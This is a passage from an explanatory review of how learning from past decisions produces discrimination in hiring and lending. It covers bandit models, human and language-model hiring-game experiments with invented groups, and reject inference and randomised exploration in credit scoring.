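Subsidies are difficult to introduce, so Komiyama and Noda also studied the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate. In their model, each firm interviews two finalists and learns something about their skill that their characteristics do not show. Without the rule, both finalists may come from the majority every time. The rule guarantees at least one minority finalist, who can make up for a low prediction by interviewing well, and the firm then learns from the hire. This works only if interviews reveal enough to outweigh the prediction.

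Under the Rooney Rule, a firm must drop one of its two strongest candidates for someone weaker if both come from the majority. This happens 68 percent of the time when ten majority and two minority candidates have the same distribution of ability. In the simulations, a permanent Rooney Rule produced more regret than no rule. Applying it to only the first 100 of 1,000 hires gave lower regret and fairer hiring.

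### When old data go stale

In Komiyama and Noda's model, firms can learn from every past hire, however old. Baek and Makhdoumi's *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination* assumes that only recent hires help, because jobs and applicants change and the employees who understood a group's qualifications leave. They use a noise variance, σ², to represent how well a firm can judge a group.

Skill in every group has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and follows a normal distribution. The firm sees each applicant's skill plus noise. A noisy signal deserves less trust, so the firm divides it by 1 + σ² to get its best guess of the applicant's skill. It hires everyone whose inferred skill exceeds a threshold τ, which is above the average. The share of the group it hires is

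q = 1 − Φ(τ·√(1 + σ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. More noise pulls all the guesses toward the average, so fewer applicants clear the threshold. The number of hires then sets the noise for the next round:

next σ² = 1 / (P·q)^b

where P is the size of the group and b sets how quickly noise falls as hires increase.

Take P = 12, τ = 1 and b = 1, which Baek and Makhdoumi use in an illustration. A steady state is a level of noise that reproduces itself, so σ² = 1/(12q). Solving this numerically gives two values:

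- At σ² = 1.24 the firm hires 6.7 percent of the group.
- At σ² = 1.99 it hires 4.2 percent.

Only the first is stable. If the noise is 1.5, the firm hires 5.7 percent, which lowers the next round's noise to 1.46. If the noise is 2.2, it hires 3.7 percent, and the noise rises to 2.26. The threshold is therefore 1.99. A group that starts below it ends up at the 6.7 percent rate, and a group that starts above it ends up with no hires. The table shows two groups with identical skills that start on either side of the threshold.

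| Round | Group A: noise | Group A: share hired | Group B: noise | Group B: share hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 4.7% | 2.20 | 3.7% |
| 4 | 1.70 | 5.0% | 2.48 | 3.1% |
| 7 | 1.58 | 5.4% | 3.76 | 1.5% |
| 8 | 1.54 | 5.6% | 5.72 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1.46 | 5.8% | over 9,000 | 0% |

With perfect information, the firm would hire 15.9 percent of each group. Noise reduces hiring, and so creates the trap, only because the firm is selective and wants people who are better than average. An employer that accepted most applicants would set τ below the average, and noise would then help weak applicants by making them look ordinary.

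Smaller groups have a lower stable hiring rate and are less able to recover from a bad start. Doubling P to 24 in the example raises the stable hiring rate from 6.7 to 12.4 percent and the threshold from 1.99 to about 4.6, so the larger group can recover from a much worse start. At P = 11, no stable state with hiring exists, and the firm eventually stops hiring from the group however well it judges the group at first. Baek and Makhdoumi prove that both disadvantages hold in general. When two groups compete for a fixed number of jobs and jobs are scarce enough, the smaller group can lose all of them even if the firm begins by hiring the same share of each group.

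They also simulated a more realistic system, which fits a regression to ten features of each applicant and refits it every round using only the latest hires. Each round had 5,000 applicants and a target of hiring 30 percent. After 100 rounds, the hiring rate in every run was either zero or between 20 and 25 percent. Larger initial datasets made the higher rate more likely. The result depends heavily on regularisation, a standard technique that pulls estimates toward zero when data are scarce. In this simulation a prediction near zero means rejection, so scarce data lead the firm to hire nobody.

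The trap also weakens if a firm can apply what it learns from one group to another, because this caps the noise. In the example, every group reaches the 6.7 percent rate if the cap is below 1.99. If the cap is 2.5, a group that starts badly settles at about 3.1 percent instead of zero.

### Short and drastic or long and mild

To restore hiring from group B, the firm has to reduce the group's noise below 1.99, which means hiring more than 4.2 percent of its applicants. If the firm hires 5 percent for a single round, the noise falls to 1.67 and hiring then rises to the 6.7 percent rate without further help. If it hires 4 percent in each of twenty rounds, the noise never falls below 2.08, and hiring gradually returns to zero when the programme ends.

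Baek and Makhdoumi show that if a good state exists for the disadvantaged group, hiring from that group for one round at the rate of a group already in the good state is always enough to get it there. If hiring still collapses afterwards, a larger temporary boost would not have had a lasting effect either. They treat equal rates as a benchmark that a firm might reach through broader recruitment, since American law prohibits explicit quotas.

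This advice depends on how quickly data lose their value. In Komiyama and Noda's model, 100 minority hires add about the same amount of evidence whether firms make them all in one round or one per round. A slow programme will therefore eventually collect enough data, although the delay still matters to the people whom firms pass over in the meantime. In Baek and Makhdoumi's model, a slow programme may never collect enough data.

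Many employers probably fall between these extremes. Baek and Makhdoumi also examine a firm with a longer memory, whose noise is a weighted average of the old level and the level implied by its latest hires. The threshold stays at 1.99, but a programme has to last longer. If the latest round counts for one fifth of the average, the 5 percent programme needs three rounds to rescue group B, and the 4 percent programme still fails. An employer could estimate how long its data stay useful by testing whether records from several years ago still improve its predictions about new hires.

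### Jobs that reveal failures and jobs that reveal successes

Better exploration does not always prevent exclusion. In *Early-Career Discrimination*, Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici (2026) study an employer that can assign a task to only one of two nearly identical workers at a time, and thinks one is slightly more likely to be highly productive. The employer balances exploration and exploitation optimally but still gives one worker far more work. The outcome depends on the kind of news the job produces about the workers' productivity.

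In some jobs, a highly productive worker has an occasional breakthrough and a less productive one never does. The employer starts with the favoured worker, but its opinion of that worker falls with every week that passes without a breakthrough. When it reaches the employer's opinion of the other worker, the employer begins to treat them equally. The favoured worker's head start lasts

t* = (1/λ) · ln[ pₐ(1 − p_b) / ((1 − pₐ)p_b) ]

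where pₐ and p_b are the initial probabilities that the favoured and the other worker are highly productive, and λ is the rate of breakthroughs. With probabilities of 51 and 50 percent and an average of one breakthrough a year, the head start is about two weeks.

In other jobs, a less productive worker makes an occasional serious mistake and a highly productive one never does. Now each quiet week improves the employer's opinion of the favoured worker, and the other worker gets a chance only after the first one fails. As the initial difference shrinks to nothing, the ratio of the second worker's expected lifetime earnings to the first's approaches

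(1 − pₐ) · λ / (λ + r)

where λ is now the rate of mistakes and r is the rate at which people discount future earnings. With pₐ = 0.51, one mistake a year and a discount rate of 5 percent, the ratio is 47 percent. Even if the employer recognised a bad worker instantly, it would rise only to 49 percent, because the second worker never gets a chance if the first one is good.

Economists call the first kind "star jobs" and the second "guardian jobs". Bardhi and colleagues give athletes and high-stakes salespeople as examples of star jobs, and airline pilots and surgeons doing routine operations as examples of guardian jobs. If a job produces both kinds of news, the outcome for nearly identical workers depends on which kind arrives faster.

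The contrast can reverse when the employer's initial opinions differ widely. In the 2023 version of the paper, Bardhi and colleagues give an example with probabilities of two thirds and one third, in which the earnings gap is slightly larger in the job that reveals successes.

Lending looks more like a guardian job, since a default is a sudden failure and each on-time payment is mildly reassuring. But the spiral also requires that the lender have too little money to fund every worthwhile applicant, so that it has to choose among them. Otherwise it can lend to both groups and learn about both.

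The employer in this model loses almost nothing by favouring one worker, so it has no financial reason to change. In Komiyama and Noda's model, by contrast, exploration makes hiring fairer and more efficient. Bardhi and colleagues suggest hiding group membership from the employer, which would equalise earnings at almost no cost when groups are this similar. A pass-fail interview helps less, because two good workers or two bad workers usually get the same result. Even if the interview is almost perfectly accurate, it puts the worker who would otherwise come second first at most a quarter of the time when the two are nearly identical. A finely graded score breaks more of these ties and can bring the figure close to one half. Flexible wages don't solve the problem, because employers still hire the workers they expect to be most productive first.

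### Ratings that depend on who is already employed

These models assume that once a firm hires someone, it eventually sees how good that person is. Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann (2025), in *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback*, drop this assumption. In their model, employees rate people like themselves more highly, and those whom a firm hires today help to rate tomorrow's workers:

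expected rating of group i = true average of group i × f(group i's share of past hires)

The function f never decreases as the group's share grows. The firm sees only the ratings but wants to maximise true performance.

Suppose f is a group's share of past hires, and two groups each have a true average of 0.5. If one group makes up 70 percent of past hires, its average rating is 0.35 and the other's is 0.15. A firm that follows the ratings hires more of the first group, which widens the gap. Even if the smaller group had a true average of 0.6 and the larger group 0.4, the smaller group would receive lower ratings whenever the larger group made up more than 60 percent of past hires.

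UCB cannot reliably avoid this problem. Faw and colleagues prove that its regret can grow in proportion to the number of hires, because its bonus corrects for missing data but not for distorted ratings. A firm that knew f exactly could undo the distortion by dividing each rating by f, but this would multiply the variance of the ratings by 400 for a group with, say, 5 percent of past hires.

Their solution is to hire from each group in turn, compare the ratings, and drop a group only when it falls clearly behind. Alternating brings the groups' shares closer together, so the distortion gradually cancels out of the comparison. The firm does not need to know f, but the proof requires that it make a long series of hires and know the length in advance.

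### Evidence from outside simulations

Komiyama and Noda, Baek and Makhdoumi, and Faw and colleagues support their theorems with simulations, not employers' records. In their 2023 version, Bardhi and colleagues point to studies that found a lasting gender pay gap among American surgeons, and racial wage gaps that start small and widen with experience. A job that mainly reveals failures would produce both patterns, but so could continuing prejudice or unequal access to training. In the 2026 version, they call for more empirical work and propose classifying jobs by their performance ratings, which should have a long tail of rare failures in guardian jobs and of rare successes in star jobs.

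In 2003, about 70 percent of players in the American National Football League were Black, but only three of its 32 teams had head coaches of colour. The league then adopted the Rooney Rule, which required teams to interview at least one minority candidate for each head coach vacancy. The American Economic Association's *The failure of “soft” affirmative action* (2021) says the policy failed to increase the hiring of minority head coaches. *Why the Rooney Rule Fumbles*, by Farajollahzadeh, Lee and colleagues, describes the evidence across the industries that have adopted such rules as inconclusive. Komiyama and Noda's model could explain a failure if the interviews were uninformative, but the football results neither confirm nor refute the model without a measure of how much interviews reveal.

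Baek and Makhdoumi apply their model to American college admissions, where the Supreme Court ended affirmative action in 2023 after decades of use. Early data showed lower Black enrolment at about three quarters of colleges. They suggest, as one possible interpretation, that the policy may never have pushed colleges past the threshold for lasting change. The drop could equally mean that colleges had been offsetting disadvantages that arise before students apply.

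Laboratory studies test the learning process more directly. Komiyama and Noda cite one in which the effects of affirmative action were short-lived if it ended before participants had changed their beliefs. Gao and Bai (2025) found in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning* that sharing information about hires can create bias among human participants as well as simulated ones.

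## Experiments in which people and language models invented group differences

Nobody can be certain that two groups in a real labour market are equally able, but researchers can make them equal in an experiment. Any difference that participants come to see must then have another cause. Psychologists have run such experiments with people, and computer scientists have repeated one of them with language models.

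### People who chose whom to meet

Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, asked 2,404 online participants to imagine a city with four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, a participant picked someone from one group to help with a small business and earned a point, worth one cent, if that person helped. In the main conditions, people from every group helped 90 percent of the time. For comparison, the program picked the people for other participants, ten from each group.

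In the first experiment, participants who chose for themselves met their favourite group 22 times on average, and the others 10, 7 and 5 times. They then estimated how many times out of 100 each group would help, and their answers averaged 86 for the favourite and 67, 57 and 42 for the others.

Participants who met the groups at random also rated them differently, but chance can explain this. The standard deviation of their four estimates averaged 6.6 points, and chance would produce about 7.6 points if the groups were equally helpful and each was met ten times. For participants who chose which groups to meet, the average standard deviation was 18 points. The effect was smaller in the second experiment, which was five times as large. The standard deviations there were 8.8 points for random meetings and 12.9 for chosen ones.

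Simulated learners using Thompson sampling developed the same kind of preference. They start with an estimate of 0.5 for every group. One success raises a group's estimate to 0.67 and a second to 0.75, while untried groups stay at 0.5. The true rate is 0.9, so the learner underrates an ignored group by 40 percentage points even though nobody from that group has refused to help. This differs from the hot stove effect, where early bad results drive the learner away. Some participants may likewise have answered "about 50" for groups they barely knew, which would reflect uncertainty more than a low opinion. But in the first experiment, participants who made choices also rated the groups as more different in warmth and competence, which is harder to explain as uncertainty.

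The second experiment also tested whether people had to make the choices themselves to believe that the groups differed. Some participants watched a replay of another participant's choices and results. Their estimates varied slightly more between groups than the choosers' estimates did, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. Seeing a lopsided record was therefore enough to produce the belief. A manager who inherits a firm's hiring records could presumably form the same impressions without having hired anyone.

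### From favourites to job stereotypes

The travel game could only make one group look better than another. *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (Bai, Griffiths and Fiske, 2025) turned it into a hiring game with 20 jobs to test whether people would also come to see groups as suited to different work. The jobs fall into four classes according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors rank high on both, lawyers on competence only, childcare aides on warmth only, and janitors on neither. One person from each group applies for each vacancy, and every applicant has a 90 percent chance of succeeding in the job if hired.

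The experiment had 1,310 participants. Those who made the hiring decisions sorted the groups into different kinds of work far more than random choice did. They also rated the groups as further apart in warmth and competence than did participants who watched the city's mayor hire at random. One participant hired mostly Aimas for jobs like doctor and mostly Wekis for jobs like childcare aide, then rated Aimas as warm and competent and Wekis as warm but incompetent. Participants also generalised between similar jobs, for example by hiring Rekus as cashiers and dishwashers after Rekus had done well as custodians. Not everyone behaved this way, and the participants were online workers, not hiring managers.

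In a further experiment with 807 people, Bai and colleagues tried three changes: a bonus for variety, a lower success rate, and a travel restriction that usually made two of the groups unavailable. All three made hiring more varied, by broadly similar amounts. They also brought the ratings of the groups closer together, but the lower success rate had about twice as much effect on ratings as the other two.

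### Language models in the same game

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, had language models play the hiring game. Before filling each new vacancy, a model reads all its earlier choices and their results in the conversation, but its parameters do not change during the game. Each model played 30 games of 40 rounds with each type of prompt.

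To measure the sorting, they used a stratification index, which runs from 0 to 2:

index = 2 − average over groups of H, where H = −Σ p·log₂ p

Here p is the share of a group's hires in each of the four job classes. H is 2 if the group's hires are spread evenly across the classes and 0 if they are all in one class. Suppose each group gets ten of the 40 jobs, and the hires in all four groups follow the same pattern, except that each group has a different main class.

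| Each group's ten hires, by job class | H | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 1.97 | 0.03 |
| 7, 2, 1, 0 | 1.16 | 0.84 |
| 8, 2, 0, 0 | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| 9, 1, 0, 0 | 0.47 | 1.53 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

Random assignment scored 0.25 because it rarely divides ten hires evenly. People scored 0.84, which corresponds to the second row, and the leading models averaged 1.39.

| Decision-maker | Index |
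|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, asked to reason first | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

The January 2026 revision of the paper reports the same main scores as the first version. The models also sorted strongly in two other settings, averaging 1.13 when placing refugees in Canadian cities and 1.26 when assigning conscripts to military branches.

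The index measures how well a worker's group predicts the kind of job that worker gets, so it does not detect the exclusion of a group from all jobs. An employer that gave all 40 jobs to Tufas would show no sorting, because a worker's group would not help predict the kind of job.

Within each model family, newer and larger models sorted more. Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as the older Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. Models that did better on BBQ, a standard question-and-answer test for social bias, tended to do worse in the hiring game. Wu and colleagues suggest that more capable models infer more precisely from past results and so repeat what worked sooner. They also cite three studies of bandit tasks in which language models tended to stick with the first option that succeeded.

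However, strong sorting can arise without beliefs about groups. An employer could follow a rule of hiring from the same group for a class of jobs until someone fails, then switching. With a 90 percent success rate and ten vacancies in the class, the first group would fill 6.5 of them on average, and all ten in 39 percent of games. That is close to how people behaved. The psychologists asked participants afterwards what they thought of the groups, but the models' index scores measure only their choices.

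### Why the favoured group changes from run to run

Wu and colleagues measured how much each group's mix of jobs differed between games, to test whether the models had learned to link names with jobs from their training data. If the models had learned that "Tufa" sounds like a doctor's name, for example, Tufas should become doctors in every game. The measure is 0 if the mix never changes. If a model separated the groups completely but matched them to job classes at random in each game, a group would get the same class in one out of four pairs of games, and the measure would be 0.75. The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47, so in most cases the matches depended heavily on what happened during the game. An audit that pooled many games might find nothing wrong, because each group could get a fair share of every kind of job overall.

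In a further check, each model filled 400 single vacancies with no history under each type of prompt. Their choices scored between 0.03 and 0.23 on the stratification index. Because these scores are below the 0.25 for random assignment, Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had no initial associations. But that baseline comes from games of 40 choices. Over 400 choices, chance would produce a score of only about 0.02 if the model picked each group about equally often. When Claude Sonnet 4 answered directly, some of its sorting probably did come from the names. It had the highest score, 0.23, and its job assignments varied least between games, at 0.30, even though it separated the groups almost completely.

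Existing stereotypes had a much stronger effect when the researchers replaced the invented names with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian, and used jobs that Americans associate with each group. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash again sorted groups heavily into different jobs, with scores from 1.21 to 1.52, but the matches between groups and jobs were much more consistent between runs, with measures from 0.14 to 0.30. A hiring tool that has applicants' ethnicity may therefore repeat old stereotypes more than it invents new ones.

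### What reduced the sorting

Asking a model to reason before answering usually lowered its score only slightly. Raising the temperature to 1.5, which makes a model's word choices more random, had no significant effect on three of the four models tested. The fourth model's score, that of Qwen 2.5 72B, fell to 0.91, still above the human score. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also sorted strongly when they ran as agents that could reason and use a tool to make each hire.

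A lower success rate helped more. If only 10 percent of hires succeed, most first choices fail, so a model is less likely to repeat them. At that rate, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.31 when it reasoned first but still 1.23 when it answered directly. Wu and colleagues then gave each job a more realistic success rate, between 6 and 87 percent, based on the model's own estimate of how many people could do it. When answering directly, GPT-4o had scored below random assignment at the 10 percent rate, but it scored 0.82 with the realistic rates, or 0.60 when it reasoned first.

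In the refugee setting, extra information about candidates reduced sorting by ethnic group because it gave the models something other than ethnicity to use. Adding two relevant details, age and education, lowered the index by an average of 0.70, and adding two irrelevant ones, hair colour and tattoo shape, lowered it by 0.42. Gemini and Claude still scored around 0.7 in some of these tests.

Appeals to fairness had mixed results. The researchers tried asking the model to be fair, giving it a system prompt about values such as equality, and describing the city as one that values diversity. These sometimes worked, but much less well than a bonus for variety. The bonus for each hire was

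1 / (1 + number of earlier hires from that group in that class of jobs)

Hiring the first Tufa lawyer therefore earns the employer a bonus of 1, and hiring a second person from that group for a job in the same class earns 0.5. With ten vacancies in each class, an employer who rotates the groups collects about 27 bonus points over the whole game, while one who always fills each class from the same group collects about 12. This 15-point difference is large compared with the 36 points that successful hires earn on average. All the models except Gemini responded by sorting less than random assignment does, and less than people offered the same bonus.

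The bonus works by changing the goal, so its effect is not evidence that the models became better at learning about groups. In a version of the experiment where each group really was suited to one class of jobs, the bonus lowered the share of successful hires because it penalised the right matches.

### Sorting without any loss of performance

In the standard game, 40 hires bring an average of 36 successes however the employer distributes them, so every strategy has zero regret. Exploration doesn't lower this average, although Bai and colleagues describe it as involving a loss, and a player who doesn't know that the groups are equal might expect one. The models did not do badly at the task the researchers set, but their hiring was harmful because it gave one group the lawyers' jobs and another the janitors' jobs, although both could do either.

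A test with unequal groups comes closer to measuring lost performance. For each class of jobs, the four groups had success rates of 90, 85, 80 and 75 percent, and each group was best at a different class. Over 40 rounds, always hiring from the best group for the job would yield 36 successes on average, compared with 33 for hiring at random. After the last round, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which group was most likely to succeed in a job from each class. The models were right 26.3 percent of the time, barely better than the 25 percent expected from guessing.

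The question is hard, which explains much of this failure. An employer who tried every group equally often would see only two or three results for each group in each class. If they then named the group with the best record, guessing between ties, they would be right only about a third of the time. In an 80-round game, this would rise to about 39 percent, but the models stayed at 26.2 percent, with a margin of error of about four points. This lack of improvement is better evidence of poor exploration than the original result.

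Another experiment suggests that tests can exaggerate bias when participants lose nothing by being biased. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), language-model agents belonged to two arbitrarily named groups and divided ten points between a member of their own group and a member of the other. When they could keep nothing for themselves, the group label shifted the split by a median of about 6 points. When giving points away left them with fewer, the effect fell to about 2. The history of earlier rounds had a larger effect, of about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of 15 models. The experiment tested loyalty, not hiring, but it suggests that models might sort groups less if sorting led to fewer successful hires.

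### Newer models and hiring tools in use

The models with published scores are now old. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* (2026) lists GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as the newest models in the hiring experiment, but gives no separate scores for them. It reports that models overall scored 65 percent higher than people, which matches the earlier averages of 1.39 for models and 0.84 for people. The trend within model families suggests that newer models would sort at least as much as older ones, but this is an extrapolation.

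*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined pymetrics, a commercial tool that screens applicants through online games, and found that hiring algorithms can disadvantage some groups. A summary by Stanford (2026) reports bias against Black and Asian applicants, and signs that some people were repeatedly turned away from several jobs. A frozen model could produce the same pattern, so these results are not evidence that the tool learned a bias from its own selections.

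Repeated rejection by the same vendor's software suggests how invented biases could become more serious. If employers' systems all shared one record of past hires, the same early accidents would affect applicants at every firm, whereas if each system learned separately, a group that one firm came to see as janitors might do well at another. In either case, the employers would first have to feed the results of their hires back to the model. Those results may take months to arrive, while in the game they appear after every choice.

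## Loans never made: how lenders learn about rejected applicants

Retraining a lender's credit model on approved loans may fix its errors about the applicants it refuses, depending on the direction of the errors and on how the model generalises from one applicant to another.

### One cut-off over four rounds

Suppose again that a lender earns 100 dollars on a repaid loan and loses 900 on a default, so it breaks even when 90 percent of borrowers repay. Applicants with a credit score of 620 repay 90 percent of the time, and the repayment rate rises by one percentage point for every 10 points of score, so the right cut-off is 620. The lender's estimates of the repayment rate start four percentage points too high or too low at every score, and after each round it moves them halfway towards the rates it has just observed.

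| Round | Estimates start too high | Estimates start too low, each score learned separately | Estimates start too low, one line fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 580 | 660 | 660 |
| 2 | 600 | 660 | 640 |
| 3 | 610 | 660 | 630 |
| 4 | 615 | 660 | 625 |

A lender that sets its cut-off too low sees the defaults and can correct it, but one that sets it too high sees no losses. An applicant with a score of 650 has a 93 percent chance of repaying, and the loan would earn 30 dollars on average, but a lender that learns about each score separately never finds this out. The lender in the last column does, because borrowers above 660 repay more often than it expected, and this raises the fitted line's predictions for lower scores too. This works only if the same line holds below the cut-off. It also does little for a group with its own term in the model, such as people with no credit file,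 if the lender approves almost none of them.

Retraining can even spoil a correct cut-off. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, study a lender that sets its cut-off from its estimates of the typical scores of people who repay and people who default. Suppose repayers average 700 and defaulters 600, both groups have a standard deviation of 50, and the two are equally common. If rejecting a repayer costs as much as approving a defaulter, the best cut-off is 650. But the lender sees repayment only for the people it approves, and above 650 repayers average 714 and defaulters 676, because the low scorers in both groups are missing. If it doesn't correct for this and uses only its latest data, it moves its cut-off to 695, then 726, then 750. The share of would-be repayers it approves falls from 84 percent to 16 percent. A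 lender that starts too low, at 550, also overshoots, moving to 657 and then 700. Yang and colleagues prove that without exploration such a lender ends up overestimating the typical scores wherever it starts.

Many credit models avoid this mistake because they estimate the chance of repayment at a given score, not the typical score of a repayer. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that such estimates can stay correct if approval depended only on information that is also in the model. But the data still cause problems in practice. They simulated a lender that retrained a flexible machine-learning model on its approved loans over 500 batches of applicants. The model improved as its data grew, but the share of bad loans among those it approved stayed about six percentage points higher, on average, than under a model trained on all applicants. Testing the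 model on approved applicants would have given the lender little warning, because the test estimate was that 1.4 percent of loans would go bad, while the true figure for new applicants was 21 percent.

### Guessing the missing outcomes

Lenders have long tried to fill the gap with reject inference, which assigns an outcome to people who never got a loan. Its methods make different assumptions.

- The crudest method labels every rejected applicant as a defaulter.
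- Hard cut-off augmentation scores the rejected applicants with a model fitted to approved ones and labels them by that score. It therefore copies any mistake the model makes about people unlike its borrowers.
- Parcelling sorts rejected applicants into score ranges and assigns defaults at random, at a rate that the lender chooses for each range. The lender usually sets this rate higher than for approved applicants with similar scores, but has no data from which to choose it.
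- Reweighting counts approved borrowers more heavily if they resemble the whole pool of applicants. It can't help with people who resemble nobody the lender has approved.
- The Heckman model estimates approval and repayment together, to allow for information that affected the decision but is missing from the data. It relies on assumptions about how the two are related.

Missing information often makes it hard to learn about rejected applicants. If staff turn down applicants because of court judgments that are not in the model's data, the rejected applicants are riskier than approved ones who look identical on paper. In simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, the Heckman model did best once staff overrode more than a fifth of decisions, but it did badly when decisions were fully automatic.

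Researchers can rarely check these guesses, because they too lack the outcomes of rejected applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues could check them because Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random. They also tested their own method, which extends the one in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and Lessmann, 2019). It labels only the rejected applicants about whom a simple model is confident, and leaves out those least like approved borrowers and those so similar that they would add little. The table gives the share of loans that go bad when the lender approves the applicants each model rates safest, averaged over approval rates from 20 to 40 percent.

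| Treatment of rejected applicants | Bad loans among those approved |
|---|---|
| Label all as defaulters | 31.4% |
| Hard cut-off augmentation | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 24.0% |
| Ignore them | 23.9% |
| Heckman model | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 23.5% |
| Selective labelling (the new method) | 22.1% |

Most established methods made almost no difference, and labelling all rejected applicants as defaulters made results clearly worse. The new method prevented about 18 bad loans per 1,000 approvals. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that reject inference has modest potential.

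They had more success with a similar idea for testing models. Their procedure randomly assigns each rejected applicant an outcome, using a probability taken from an earlier credit score, and then measures the model's accuracy on approved and rejected applicants together. It repeats this many times and averages the results. On a standard measure of ranking accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the usual test on approved applicants was wrong by 0.12 and the new one by 0.01. They estimate that a lender could raise profit by about 8 percent by using the procedure to decide how many applicants to approve. That estimate combines Monedo's default data with loan sizes and interest rates typical of American lending.

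### Lenders that approved people at random

Monedo's random sample is also direct evidence about rejected applicants. A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row. Of ordinary approved loans, 39 percent went bad, compared with 66 percent of those in the random sample. Monedo normally approved 20 to 40 percent of applicants. If the 39 percent rate applied to them, then between 73 and 84 percent of the people it normally refused would have had bad loans. The model was right about most of them, but roughly one in five would have repaid.

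The sample produced about 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary approvals would have. These would cost the lender about $234,000, assuming it recovered nothing from defaulters and lost $440 per loan, the average principal and interest in the profit calculations by Kozodoi and colleagues. The sample gives the overall bad rate to within about two percentage points. But a group that made up a tenth of applicants would contribute only 197 loans, so the estimate for that group would have a margin of error of almost seven points in either direction.

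A lender can spend less by randomising only among people it nearly approved. Karlan and Zinman (2008) arranged this for *Expanding Credit Access* with one of South Africa's largest microlenders, whose managers suspected that branch staff were too strict. For two months in 2004, eight branches divided the new applicants they would normally have refused into 705 clear rejections and 787 marginal ones. The clear rejections could not get a loan. Software randomly selected some of the marginal applicants for the loan officer to approve, with probability 0.5 for those with better credit scores and 0.25 for those with worse ones.

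The loan officers had financial reasons to avoid risk, and they lent to only 53 percent of the 325 applicants whom the software had picked. Their discretion suits a study of what happens when a lender relaxes its standards, but it complicates learning about repayment. The lender saw results only for marginal applicants whom an officer had also approved, so a model trained on these loans would probably be too optimistic about the rest.

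Karlan and Zinman found some evidence that the marginal loans made money, though substantially less than ordinary ones, and the exact profit depends on assumptions about costs. The interest rate helps explain the profit: the standard loan cost 11.75 percent a month on the original balance for four months, so a loan of 1,000 rand brought in 1,470. Even if defaulters paid nothing, the lender would recover its principal as long as 68 percent of borrowers repaid, before counting its other costs. Typically, about 20 percent of its new borrowers defaulted. A lender with much lower rates could lose money on the same applicants. This lender became part of a bank holding company before it could apply the results, so nobody knows whether it would have relaxed its standards permanently.

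Karlan and Zinman's *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* describes a trial in which a lender in Manila also accepted some marginal applicants at random. Each of these three lenders randomised for a particular study or sample, not as a permanent part of its lending, so none is an example of epsilon-greedy loan approval.

### Exploring above a floor

The South African trial had an exploration probability and a floor below which nobody got a loan. Yang and colleagues turn the same two ingredients into an algorithm that adjusts itself as it learns, which they call bounded exploration. In each round the lender:

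1. sets the cut-off that would make the fewest mistakes if its current estimates were right;
2. sets a floor below the cut-off;
3. approves everyone above the cut-off, approves applicants between the floor and the cut-off with probability ε, and refuses everyone below the floor;
4. updates its estimates from the results and usually lowers ε.

The lender sets the floor so that, if its estimates are right, half of the defaulters between the floor and the cut-off score below its estimate for the typical defaulter. In the earlier example, defaulters really average 600 and repayers 700. If the lender wrongly puts the typical defaulter at 620, its cut-off is 660 and its floor is 580, as far below 620 as the cut-off is above it. But 58 percent of the defaulters in that range, rather than half, score below 620. The lender therefore lowers its estimate to 615, which splits them evenly. Repeating these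 steps with large samples gives estimates of 610, 607 and 604, while the cut-off falls towards 650.

The floor makes exploration cheaper. With 1,000 applicants and ε = 0.1, the lender makes about 37 exploratory loans in the first round, of which 27 default. Without a floor it would make about 55, of which 44 default. Almost none of the extra 18 loans would be repaid, because few good borrowers score below 580. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, exploring without a floor corrected the estimates faster and led to fewer mistakes in total. Exploring with a floor did better when they gave more weight to mistakes on applicants whose scores were further from the cut-off.

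The lender sees every result from above the cut-off but only a fraction ε of those from below. To correct this imbalance, the algorithm uses each result from above the cut-off with probability ε when it updates its estimates. A lender could instead keep all the results and weight them by choice probability, a technique auditors also use.

Yang and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the truth if the scores of repayers and of defaulters each have a single peak, only one feature of each distribution is unknown, and the cut-off always lies between the two estimated typical scores. They also require ε to stay above zero, but here too it must also not shrink too fast. The limit of one unknown per distribution is the most restrictive condition for a real lender, whose model may contain hundreds of uncertain quantities.

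Yang and colleagues tested the algorithm on 174,048 American FICO credit scores, treating the people scored as applicants who arrive one after another. The lender began with estimates based on 0.3 percent of the data. On a scale from 0 to 1, its estimate of the average score of repayers was 0.018 too high for White applicants and 0.036 too high for the others. The algorithm corrected the estimates for both groups and improved accuracy. It also improved equality of opportunity, meaning that people who would repay had more similar chances of approval in the two groups. Yang and colleagues show these gains as curves and do not state their size.

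This test used far more exploration than a lender would accept. The published algorithm starts with ε = 1, and in the FICO test ε fell by 0.1 after every 17,000 applicants. Averaged over the run, an applicant between the floor and the cut-off had about a 55 percent chance of a loan. The test therefore shows that the method works with heavy exploration, but not how it would perform at the few percent a lender might tolerate.

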